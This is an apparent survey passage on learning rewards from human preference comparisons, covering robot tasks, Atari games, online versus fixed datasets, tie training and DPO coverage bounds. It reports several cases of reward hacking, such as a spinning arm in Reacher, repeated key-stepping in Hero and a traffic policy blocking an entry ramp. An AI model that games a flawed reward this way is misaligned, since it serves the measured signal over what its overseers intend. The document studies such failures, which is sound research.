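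The robot in Feeding moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, negative when the spoon is behind it. One part of the true reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. Most training trajectories approached from the front, where −|d| and −d are equal, and the learned reward followed the signed distance, which is a relevant feature in the wrong form. When the spoon is 0.3 metres behind the mouth, the true value is −0.3, but a network that has learned −d gives +0.3.

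In Itch Scratching, the robot kept the tool near the itch and turned the last section of its arm in a circle. The reward network had put weight on the movements of two joints, and here too it had failed to distinguish signed from absolute distance. Real scratching requires contact near the right spot, far enough from the last contact point, and with a force below some maximum. A feature such as force matters only when the other conditions hold, but the network's weights stayed roughly constant over the whole trajectory.

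The way the data was generated doesn't seem to explain the failure. Tien and colleagues compared their noisy expert trajectories in Reacher with trajectories from saved checkpoints, as in T-REX, and the noisy ones gave similar or better policies. Penalising behaviour unlike the data didn't repair the rewards, and neither did collecting more comparisons during training.

### Distractors, labels and network size

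Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. Removing distractors from the network's input helped greatly in Reacher, where the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the joints. Without joint angles or rotation speeds in its input, the network could not reward spinning directly. The policy's performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors they left in.

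In the Feeding task, removing distractors didn't help, because distance to the mouth is a relevant feature and has to stay. In Itch Scratching, the policy still failed with the distractors removed, a larger dataset and network, and perfect labels. It improved sharply once the network received an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The network's existing inputs already contained the information needed to work this out, but it hadn't learned to combine them.

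Performance rose steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, it rose and then fell below that of the smallest network. With small datasets, larger networks did worse.

Errors in the labels made policies much worse, even though test accuracy remained high. Tien and colleagues simulated a labeller who chose at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, one who gave later steps more weight, one who flipped 10% of labels, and one who skipped any pair in which both trajectories were poor. For the random labeller and the one who skipped pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

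The random labeller's errors mostly distorted the fit, whereas in the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, Bradley-Terry errors help because their frequency can be used to estimate how far apart two returns are. That theorem assumes many labels for each pair. In these datasets each pair occurred once and fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, so the error rate carried little information. Moving to a larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels appeared to make the policy worse.

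The labeller who skipped poor pairs made no mistakes, but skipping changed the composition of the dataset by removing comparisons between bad and slightly less bad behaviour. The resulting policy was far worse than with all pairs. This supports the first view more than the second, although skipping may also have reduced the number of comparisons.

### Failures that better trajectories could fix

The Feeding results also weaken the case against breadth. Success rose from 0.057 to 0.603 as the dataset grew, and it was 0.973 in a separate experiment with all the relevant features visible. The difference probably comes from a larger reward network. Tien and colleagues' standard network had two layers of 128 and 64 units, but they report the same estimate of distribution shift for the 0.973 result as for a network with three layers of 256 units. If the larger network explains the difference, more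 data of the same kind and a larger network nearly solved the task.

The failure in Feeding was a gap in coverage. The noisy expert's data ranged in quality from random to expert, but it didn't cover a wide range of behaviour and rarely showed the spoon behind the head. Comparisons of a spoon behind the head with a spoon at the mouth would contradict a reward that follows signed distance, just as the comparison of BB with BC corrected the reward for C. Comparisons with fast-spinning arms would do the same in Reacher.

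Someone who holds the second view can reply that somebody first has to think of the missing behaviour. A person designing the Feeding dataset might think of the space behind the head, but it is harder to foresee that an arm will fold up and spin. Correcting that failure may also leave another in place.

A broad dataset can be enough to learn a good reward, as in HalfCheetah. With 780 comparisons, Tien and colleagues again found that the learned reward scored a poor policy above a good one. With 7,140, it scored the two almost equally, and the policy trained on it had a true return of 2,968, against 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. With 52,326, the learned reward correctly scored the better policy much higher. The policy trained on this reward had a true return of only 1,237, but that was because the optimiser failed to find an existing policy with a much higher learned return.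 Tien and colleagues attribute the good reward to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input.

HalfCheetah is also the task where McKinney and colleagues found that narrow data harm new policies and where T-REX did well with trajectories of mixed quality. Some of the best evidence for breadth therefore comes from a task in which one visible feature determines nearly every comparison. Expecting the same benefit in a task like Itch Scratching would be risky.

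In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds to study the same problem in fixed datasets. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there ends with still water, so a reward for still water explains the labels, but a policy can collect that reward by standing still anywhere.

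The trajectories came from an almost random policy, an intermediate one and an expert, but at most 10% of them had low returns. Chen and colleagues chose this limit because failures are expensive to collect in real life. The limit also left few trajectories in which the agent stops in the wrong place, which are the ones that distinguish still water from reaching the goal.

The proposed remedy, IMPEC, selects trajectories whose place in a ranking would give the most information about the reward. The labeller answers enough questions to insert each one into a single ranked list, which then yields further comparisons. For example, if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. With the same number of questions, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 in a world with lava and from 12.9 to 18.1 in an empty one. These averages cover only five runs, and the variation between runs was large.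 The improvement was statistically clear in only one of the six worlds, and two worlds showed almost none.

Chen and colleagues also gave the ordinary method more randomly chosen comparisons. Some runs still failed with 900, but with 1,500 the results were as consistent as IMPEC's were with 300 answers from the labeller. The correlation between still water and success was imperfect, so a large enough sample contained exceptions, whereas more cubes of the same colours would have contained none.

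The cube experiment supports this. Doubling the comparisons from 1,000 to 2,000 per task improved the ordinary methods only slightly. Training one network on four tasks at once, two where the larger cube was red and two where it was blue, helped more. With camera images, accuracy after the colour swap rose from 17% to 53% on the picking task and from 5% to 59% on a pulling task. The added trajectories stopped colour from predicting size, although they were no better or worse than the existing ones.

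Another way to break the link is to ask people for their reasons. The same researchers attached to each comparison the statement that the cube was larger, and trained the network to account for the choice using the part of its representation that matched the statement. In the version without images, this raised accuracy on the picking task after the swap to 82% when the network learned two tasks together, and to 91% with 2,000 comparisons per task. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. These reasons were synthetic and always correct, but reasons given by people may not be.

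### Failures that trajectories can't fix

Tien and colleagues also withheld information about the food from the reward network in Feeding. The network's input included the spoon and the robot but not whether food was on the spoon, on the floor or in the person's mouth. Success fell from 0.973 to 0.040, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food.

A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time. It didn't need to observe the food, because the true reward indicated when a movement had spilled some. The learned reward can't provide this signal. If a full spoon and an empty one look identical to the network, it assigns them the same value. The mix of trajectories can change that value, for example by changing how often the spoon arrives full, but it can't make the network assign the two spoons different values. For that,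 the designer has to add a sensor or a feature, or give the network earlier steps that show what happened to the food.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply causal inference to reward learning for language models. They assume that a limited set of features determines the reward. A reward model trained on existing comparisons can then predict preferences for new text only if every combination of these features occurs in the data. If formal responses always concern professional topics, the model can't separate the effect of tone from that of topic. New comparisons with the missing combinations would solve this problem.

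Their other main condition is that nothing unrecorded influences both which responses people see and which they prefer. Their example is a medical chatbot whose users write their own questions. Experts ask about specialised topics, get answers full of jargon and like them. If the dataset doesn't record who is an expert, the reward model may learn that jargon is good for everyone who asks about those topics. Collecting more conversations in the same way would repeat the pattern. To prevent this, the developers would have to record users' expertise or assign questions to users at random. Even then, experts and lay people may want different answers.

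Labelling errors may also depend on a feature. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe labellers who overlook a small but important object, or who misjudge a robot because its joints apply very different forces. They introduced errors that depended on such properties into 10% to 40% of the labels in simulated robot tasks, then tested a method designed to detect and remove wrong labels. In some settings, the policies it trained did much worse than with the same share of random errors. Ordinary methods with no error detection outperformed it in most settings. There were exceptions, such as a walking robot on which errors tied to joint forces were easier to filter out than random ones.

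Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but errors that correlate with a feature accumulate. If people consistently mistake fast movement for skill, a larger dataset will only add evidence for rewarding speed.

### Comparisons between equally good responses

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove that even unlimited data would not, in general, remove the weight that direct preference optimization (DPO) puts on irrelevant features. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's reward is implicit in how much more likely training has made it.

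The theorem assumes that this reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, that irrelevant features don't affect people's choices, and that differences in reward stay small. Let μ be the average difference in features between preferred and rejected responses, and Σ the matrix of average pairwise products of these differences. The weights then settle at (2/β)Σ⁻¹μ, where the constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. An irrelevant feature generally gets some weight if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it varies together with a relevant feature.

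This can happen even with perfect labels. Suppose the preferred response is better by 1 and longer by 1 in half of the pairs, and better by 3 and equally long in the other half. The better response always wins, so the labels are the same for small and large gaps in quality, and the formula gives every winner the same lead. If that lead is 1, and q and l are the weights on quality and length, the first half requires q + l = 1 and the second requires 3q = 1, so q is 1/3 and l is 2/3. A response that is better by 1 but shorter by 1 then has a lead of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the model ranks it below the worse one. Adding more pairs of these two kinds would not change the weights.

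But the result doesn't hold for every labeller. Suppose people err at the Bradley-Terry rates, so that the better response wins 73.1% of the first pairs and 95.3% of the second. Fitting these rates requires q + l = 1 and 3q = 3, which gives length no weight. This is consistent with the theorem, under which irrelevant features get weight "generically", that is, except when the terms happen to cancel. They cancel when labels follow Bradley-Terry on the same features. Unlimited data can therefore remove the weight on an irrelevant feature if the labelling model is right and the feature doesn't always change in proportion to a relevant one. The theorem matters because real labels seldom follow Bradley-Terry.

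The experiments go beyond the theorem's assumptions. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post on the same work, reports that a neural network trained on artificial data was about 25% accurate when the experimenters reversed the spurious correlations. Its accuracy stayed at that level as the dataset grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons.

Moya and colleagues propose adding *ties*, pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant ways, and labelling them at random. If a longer response beats an equally good shorter one exactly half the time, any weight on length makes the predictions worse. When ties made up a quarter of the dataset, the neural network's accuracy under reversed correlations rose to about 70%.

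They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating affected a hotel's value. Others, such as the building's age, did not affect it but correlated almost perfectly with it during training.

| Training data | Usual correlations | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
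| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two tie datasets were the same size, so the ten-point difference in the last column comes from which ties they contained. Variety among responses of equal quality helps, and a dataset that ranges from bad to good responses may not have it. Near-ties can therefore be more useful than the HalfCheetah experiment suggested. The network learns little about what is good from a pair of almost equally good gaits, but if the gaits look different and the labels are balanced, it learns to ignore those differences in appearance.

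Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, point out that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, so they choose the ties on which the scores differ most. In a new version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, where safe responses usually contained more emojis during training, the chosen ties gave 68.4% and the random ones 59.3%. The experimenters made all these ties by altering details they knew to be irrelevant, but natural data don't come with a list of such details.

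In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) model text as the product of hidden factors, some of which reflect intended preferences and some of which are spurious. They prove that data can identify the factors that reflect intended preferences, even without a measured stand-in for the spurious ones. This guarantee depends on their model of how text arises. Their method also made reward models more robust in experiments on synthetic and real data.

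Readers of the blog post pointed out in its comments that ties depend on someone judging two responses to be equally good. If that person can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the tied responses will be equally convincing but may differ in correctness, and random labels on them would teach the model to ignore correctness. A more careful judge reduces the problem, but the post's reply concedes that ties can't take the model beyond what the best available judge can recognize.

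## The case for comparing what the current policy does

Training on the Reacher task produced the spinning arm, which nobody designing a dataset would have thought to include. On the third view, people should therefore let a policy maximise the reward, watch what it does, and label that behaviour, rather than try to foresee every error in the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, argues that feedback during training adapts the reward to the states the policy is visiting, and that people can correct an error when they notice the policy exploiting it.

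### Two rounds of correction

Suppose the world with places A, B and C also has places F, G and H. The first comparisons again cover only A and B, so the first fit gives the other four places arbitrary values.

| Place | True reward | First fit | After labels on C | After labels on F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −5 | 3 | −5 | −5 |
| F | −4 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
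| G | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| H | 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Policy settles in | | C | F | A |

The policy trains on the first fit and moves towards C. As it moves, it produces segments such as AC and CC. Their true returns are −4 and −10, so people nearly always prefer AC. The first fit gives them returns of 4 and 6, so it predicts that people will choose AC only 11.9% of the time. Each label that favours AC adds a loss of about 2.1, and the next fit lowers the value of C to reduce that loss. F now has the highest learned reward, so the policy moves to F. People label what it does there, the value of F falls too, and the policy returns to A.

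Nobody had to label G. Its learned reward is too high by 2 but still lower than A's, so the error can't make the policy choose G over A. This is the main way the third view reduces the number of labels needed, since people label only to correct errors that affect behaviour.

But H is the best place, and the policy never goes there because the first fit gave it too low a reward. Comparing what the current policy does corrects rewards that are too high, but it doesn't correct rewards that are too low unless the policy visits those places by chance.

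Once the policy has settled in C, both segments of a pair are CC, so labels on such pairs give no information about C. Pairs that compare C with somewhere better must come from the policy's random variation, its earlier behaviour or a different policy.

### Collecting every label at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested how much the loop contributes by running a variant of their method in which all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. The experiments used labels generated from the true reward, 700 for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game (5,000 in this variant). The variant performed poorly. In Pong it sometimes led to a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the two paddles hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely.

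Their explanation is that a policy visits different states as it learns. A reward fitted to the early states captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can produce bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the missing part was probably the reward for winning points. An untrained player often misses the ball and seldom wins a point, so early comparisons would show that missing is bad but contain very little information about winning.

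They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout the policy's training. But the variant's failure in Pong is evidence only against relying on comparisons from early play alone, which make a particularly poor fixed dataset. A broader one might have avoided the failure. T-REX also learned from a fixed dataset, but its data came from many stages of a policy's training, and it did well in most of its Atari games.

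### When to spend the labels

If people label throughout training, researchers still have to decide how many labels to collect at each stage, and this determines the dataset's composition. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy. They then labelled at a rate proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of steps trained. The rate halves after 2 million steps and falls to a third of its initial value after 4 million. Early labels matter because a policy trained on an unfitted reward may learn bad behaviour that it never unlearns. Later labels have to cover the states the policy reaches as it improves.

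*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used a similar schedule for nine games. Its largest budget was 6,800 labels, with 500 from the initial policy and 6,300 spread over 50 million training steps. The labelling rate at step T was roughly proportional to 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000). Integrating this rate gives about 1,800 of the 6,300 labels in the first tenth of training and about 1,600 in the second half, compared with 630 and 3,150 at a constant rate. The declining rate therefore shifts the dataset towards early, weaker play.

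How long the labels stay in use also matters. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward network on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new behaviour would carry enough weight. They used 5,500 labels in total, so the comparisons of random play had all dropped out by the end. The network may have retained something from them, but it was no longer being trained to fit them. The relearners in HalfCheetah suggest that a new policy may need those comparisons, even though a policy that already plays well can do without them.

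### Freezing the reward in nine games

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a learned reward still works once labelling stops. For each game, they froze the learned reward from the most successful run and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In no game did the new policy do significantly better than the policies trained with online feedback, even though a fixed reward should have been easier to learn from than one that started out almost random and kept changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did much worse, and its predicted reward rose dramatically while its game score fell.

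They attribute some of these errors to timing. Each comparison covered clips of 25 steps, and the learned reward matched the game score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000. If the network gives the reward for picking up a key one step too early, when the character is standing next to it, the total reward is still correct in ordinary play. But a policy that keeps stepping towards the key and away again can collect the reward repeatedly without picking it up.

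Discarded labels can't explain these failures, because Ibarz and colleagues kept every label in the fit. The new policy also wasn't stuck at a clumsy stage, as may have happened in HalfCheetah, because its predicted reward was high. The optimiser had worked, but the learned reward was highest for the wrong behaviour.

With online feedback, they sometimes saw the score drop while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but these drops were temporary. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards. This is the best evidence that the kind of correction in the table happens in practice. It also means that the learned rewards still contained serious errors after thousands of labels. The original policies did well because people, or the program standing in for them, kept labelling throughout training. Someone who stops labelling but keeps training the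 policy takes the same risk as with a frozen reward.

### Demonstrations when the policy gets nowhere

In some games an untrained policy almost never scores. Two clips without points count as a tie, so the comparisons contain little information about what earns points. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, Ibarz and colleagues found no progress from preferences alone, regardless of the number of labels.

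They widened the pool of trajectories by adding three to nine demonstration episodes per game from an expert game tester. The policy first learned to imitate these, so its own trajectories, and the clips people compared, started from further into the game. In Q*bert, a policy with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement in the games that benefited. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly and the learned policies easily outscored them.

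In some experiments they also used the demonstrations to generate labels. A program paired each clip from the initial policy with a random clip from a demonstration and marked the demonstration as better. The first 500 labelled pairs contain 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 comparisons without any extra labelling time.

These automatic labels improved play in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A likely reason is that they are never ties, and they raise the learned reward for parts of the game that the initial policy seldom reaches. In Private Eye, using preference labels without the automatic ones made the policy worse than imitation alone.

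In Breakout, the automatic labels hurt performance. The expert averaged only 38 points and never used the best tactic, which is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The labels therefore favoured mediocre play. The demonstration is automatically labelled as better, without anyone comparing the two clips.

Demonstrations seem to help because they contrast with weaker play. When Ibarz and colleagues asked for labels on pairs of demonstration clips, to cover more of the game, the results didn't change.

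### Keeping people in the loop

At the 750 labels per hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, 6,800 labels take only about nine hours. But in their experiments with human labellers, a new batch came roughly every six hours, after the policy had trained for another 1.2 million steps. At that pace, a full run lasts about ten days, with labelling spread throughout. Between batches, the policy has plenty of time to exploit an error in the learned reward before anyone can correct it.

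*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes asking a person for a label in every round as impractical. It proposes collecting many trajectories first and then choosing the most informative pairs, which people can label in parallel. This reduces interruptions, but the policy may have changed by the time the labels arrive.

People also label unevenly. Christiano and colleagues attribute irregular progress on one robot to a contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule. They suspect that uneven labelling in the Atari experiments concentrated the labels on narrow parts of the games, which would unintentionally change the dataset's composition.

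Labellers who watch a policy learn may also try to steer it. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, labellers preferred clips in which the policy seemed to explore in particular directions. This created "reward pits" (the paper's term), in which the policy repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could gain reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. Another batch of labels corrects such a problem only if the labellers realise that their preferences caused it.

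Outside simulation, the most important objection is that people can give feedback on current behaviour only after it has happened. A policy controlling a physical robot might have to break the robot, or injure someone, before anyone can label that behaviour as bad. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* therefore calls for rewards that are also accurate in states the policy has never visited. Reddy and colleagues use invented trajectories for this purpose.

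### Comparisons that come too late

The 2017 method drew its clips from trajectories the current policy was producing. Many later methods reuse stored trajectories, which takes much less interaction with the environment, and they often choose comparisons from the same store. PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021, picks the pairs on which several reward networks disagree most.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that such pairs often show behaviour the current policy no longer produces. In a small test, a point had to cross a square to reach a goal, with only eight comparisons of five-step segments allowed. Choosing pairs at random or by disagreement often selected segments outside the region the policy was visiting, while choosing recent segments produced a better policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from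 Human Feedback* (2023) also supports favouring current behaviour, because labels are wasted if they improve the reward in places the policy may never visit.

The QPA method chooses pairs at random only from the latest trajectories, usually the last ten, whereas PEBBLE keeps 100. While labelling continues, QPA also draws half of the policy's training data from these recent trajectories. It cuts each labelled pair into many shorter pairs. The table gives average returns over five runs, with labels generated from the true reward.

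| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

Some of the gain may come from the other two changes. But PEBBLE also improved considerably on three tasks when Hu and colleagues changed only the choice of comparisons, and QPA's policies got worse when they took 20% or 50% of its comparisons from the whole store. So adding older, weaker behaviour to the dataset can do more harm than good when labels are few and the policy no longer behaves that way.

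Hu and colleagues support their method with a bound. Let ε be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which each further step reduces the weight of a reward. The program also estimates how much learned reward will follow each action, and α is the average error of those estimates. Compared with the true future reward, the estimates are then wrong on average by at most

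ε / (1 − γ) + α

An average reward error of 0.01 per step can contribute up to 1 when γ is 0.99. The proof requires the distribution of visited states to stay the same from one step to the next, as it does once a policy has settled into a steady pattern.

Errors in states the policy doesn't visit have no effect on this bound, which is why labelling recent behaviour is efficient. But the bound applies only to the current policy. After the next update, the policy may visit states where the learned reward is less accurate, so ε can rise again. In some of the experiments, QPA's performance stopped improving once labelling ended.

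### Keeping the comparisons varied

As a policy improves, its trajectories become more alike, and comparing them reveals less. Hu and colleagues suggest this as one reason why reducing the store to five trajectories didn't always help. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) shows how it can also leave a policy stuck. In the paper's navigation example, the first four comparisons led to a reward that favoured the wrong region, and QPA was still there after 20 comparisons. As with place H, the policy doesn't visit the better region, so no comparison raises that region's value.

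Their method trains three policies on the same learned reward. One only maximises that reward. The other two also get a bonus for visiting states that distinguish them from the rest, provided their return under the learned reward stays within 10% of the first policy's. In the navigation task, this method had an average return of −211 with four comparisons, against −406 for QPA. With ten comparisons, QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 against −127, so the extra variety helped mainly when labels were very scarce.

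Variety also made labelling easier. On a walking robot, the two methods did about equally well when the labels contained no errors. When the simulated labeller chose at random between segments whose returns differed by less than 10%, the three policies led to a return of about 750, compared with about 400 for QPA. People find similar segments hard to tell apart, so the test with errors is probably more realistic.

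These results are compatible with QPA performing worse when it used older trajectories. Those trajectories contained behaviour that the policy no longer produced, whereas the three policies in Driss and colleagues all do well on the current reward but in different ways. Giving each policy a different reward network, in the hope that their disagreement would produce variety, worked no better than QPA.

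QPA fared worse in *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Over six simulated robot-arm tasks it succeeded 53% of the time, the same as PEBBLE. It did much better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). The version of SENIOR built on PEBBLE reached 86%. SENIOR rewards the policy for visiting places that it rarely visits but that are common in the labelled data, and it asks people to compare segments with clear movements in different directions. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another method, DUO, which chooses pairs that are informative, varied and close to the current policy's behaviour.

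### Pairing the policy with something else

Another way to keep the comparisons informative is to pair the current policy's trajectories with those of a different policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learn a correction to a reward written by hand. In one task, self-driving cars should keep a motorway flowing, and the written reward is average speed. The policy that maximises it blocks the entry ramp, so no other cars can join and slow the traffic down. People then compare this policy's trajectories with those of a second, fixed policy, which imitates a few examples of human driving. The program corrects the reward, trains the policy on it and repeats the process.

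When the reward ranks a pair wrongly, the fit could correct this by lowering the value of the worse trajectory or raising that of the better one. The method adds penalties that favour lowering the worse one. With the ordinary loss alone, the fit also raised the reward for the fixed policy's mediocre actions, and performance was lower and less stable.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a modest guarantee for this procedure. They assume that labels contain no errors and depend on how far each trajectory falls short of the best possible decisions. They also assume that people compare all the current policy's trajectories with all the fixed policy's in every round, that the corrected reward reproduces every label, that the penalties fade out over time, and that each policy is optimal for the reward it trains on. If the policy then stays the same from one round to the next, its true return is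 at least as high as the fixed policy's. This is because a corrected reward can't rank an optimal policy's trajectories below another policy's, so it couldn't have reproduced a label that favoured the fixed policy. If the fixed policy is poor, the current one may still be poor too.

The labels in the experiments contained errors and followed summed reward, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The method still matched or beat every alternative by the end in all four test environments, averaged over three runs. It had the advantage of starting from a written reward. Ordinary online reward learning started from nothing, and it often oscillated or got worse as labels accumulated.

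New policies also trained reliably on the corrected rewards, unlike those in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Training for longer than during the corrections did no harm in the traffic task or a pandemic simulation, but it eventually made the policy worse in a task about giving insulin to a patient with diabetes.

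## The case for a fixed dataset and a policy kept close to it

With a fixed dataset, a wrong value for place C stays wrong, but it does no harm to a policy that never goes there. On the fourth view, the comparisons therefore need to cover only good behaviour and whatever else training allows the policy to do. Training then has to keep the policy to the behaviour that the comparisons cover, either by penalising it for moving away from the data or by giving unfamiliar behaviour a low score.

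Most of the theory supporting this view concerns language models. Training usually starts from a *reference policy*, a model that already answers reasonably well, and a penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. Many of the theorems assume that the reference policy also generated the responses being compared.

### How much the data must cover

Theorists measure coverage by dividing the probability that a policy produces a response by the probability of that response under the data distribution. A ratio of 5 means the policy produces the response five times as often as it occurs in the data. The *coverage coefficient* is an upper limit on this ratio over all prompts and responses. It is infinite if the policy can produce a response that never occurs in the data.

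The theorems differ in which policies need a small coefficient. *Single-policy coverage* requires it for only one policy, usually the best one. *Global coverage* requires it for every policy, including one that always gives the worst response. Coverage within a *KL ball* is an intermediate condition that requires it for every policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below some limit. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio over the policy's own responses. It is 0 when the two policies are identical and has no upper limit.

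Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt with A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%, and A is the best answer.

| Kind of coverage | Policies it includes | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | The one that always answers A | 2 |
| Within a KL ball | All with a KL divergence up to 0.69 | about 165 |
| Global | All | 1,000 |

The limit of 0.69 is the KL divergence of the policy that always answers A, so a tighter limit would rule out the best policy. But a policy that answers C 16.5% of the time has the same KL divergence.

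### From reward error to policy loss

The *policy loss* is the amount of true reward lost because training maximised the learned reward instead. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) bounds this loss with a three-step argument.

The policy loss is the average true reward of responses from the best policy minus that of responses from the trained policy. The same difference in learned reward is zero or negative, because the trained policy has the highest average learned reward, so subtracting it from the policy loss can't make the result smaller. The policy loss is therefore at most the average error in the learned reward difference over pairs of responses, one from each policy.

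An average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square (the square root of the average of the squares), so the root-mean-square error over these pairs is also an upper limit.

The last step moves from these pairs to pairs in the data, where the error is known to be small. If neither policy gives any response more than C times as often as the data do, any pair of responses comes up at most C² times as often. The average squared error is then at most C² times its value on the data, and taking the root gives

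policy loss ≤ C × ε

where ε is the root-mean-square error in reward differences between responses drawn from the data. If the true and the learned objective both include the same KL penalty, it cancels in the first step and the result still holds.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the error ε is 0.02. With a coefficient of 5, the policy loses at most 0.1. With a coefficient of 500, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require an error of 0.0002. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, as in the standard theorems, that would take 10,000 times as many comparisons.

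Even when the data covers the good behaviour, something also has to limit what the trained policy does. If the coefficient is 5 for the best policy and 500 for the trained one, the same steps give √(5 × 500) × 0.02 = 1, which is again uninformative.

### Direct preference optimization and the third response

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from the hotel experiment, tries to build this limit into the fit itself. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The best policy then gives a response y the probability

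π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference policy, r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. The loss then depends on the probabilities of the two compared responses under the policy and the reference policy. DPO minimises this loss by adjusting the policy directly, without needing to sample from it during training.

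Some researchers therefore described DPO as equivalent to learning a reward and then maximising it with a KL penalty. Song and colleagues object that this requires the implicit reward to be right for every response, while a fit can make it right only on the data. Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy never gives the third. With β = 1, it could look like this:

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response |
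|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Best with the KL penalty | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Another that fits the labels | 0.571 | 0.381 | 0.049 |

The last two policies make the first response 1.5 times as likely as the second, so they have the same DPO loss. The last policy's implicit rewards are too low by only 0.05, but the policy gives 4.9% of its probability to a response that nobody compared. The reference policy never gives that response, so the KL divergence is infinite. Song and colleagues conclude that DPO can't guarantee anything about the penalised objective without global coverage.

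The infinite loss overstates the harm because it comes from the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a response that appears 4.9% of the time can lower the average reward by at most 0.049. Real language models also give every response some probability, so the divergence is finite. But a policy with probabilities of 6%, 4% and 90% would also have the same DPO loss, so the loss alone doesn't exclude it. Song and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the implicit rewards are nearly right on the data.

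They also prove that global coverage would be sufficient, with a loss of at most a constant times C times the root mean squared error. But language models have no useful global coverage. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses. At least one has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ or less, so the global coefficient is at least 10⁴⁷.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

The older method fits a reward model first and then trains the policy on it, with a KL penalty computed on responses that the policy generates during training. For this method, Song and colleagues need to assume coverage only within a KL ball around the reference policy, if the learned reward stays between −R and R for every response. The reference policy itself has no penalty. Moving away from it can raise the learned reward by at most 2R, so the trained policy's penalty can't exceed 2R, and its KL divergence from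 the reference policy can't exceed 2R/β, where β is the weight on the penalty.

This method also fails on the counterexample if the learned reward has no limits, because the reward model could then give the third response an arbitrarily high score. Assuming limits is reasonable in practice, since developers commonly clip or normalise rewards.

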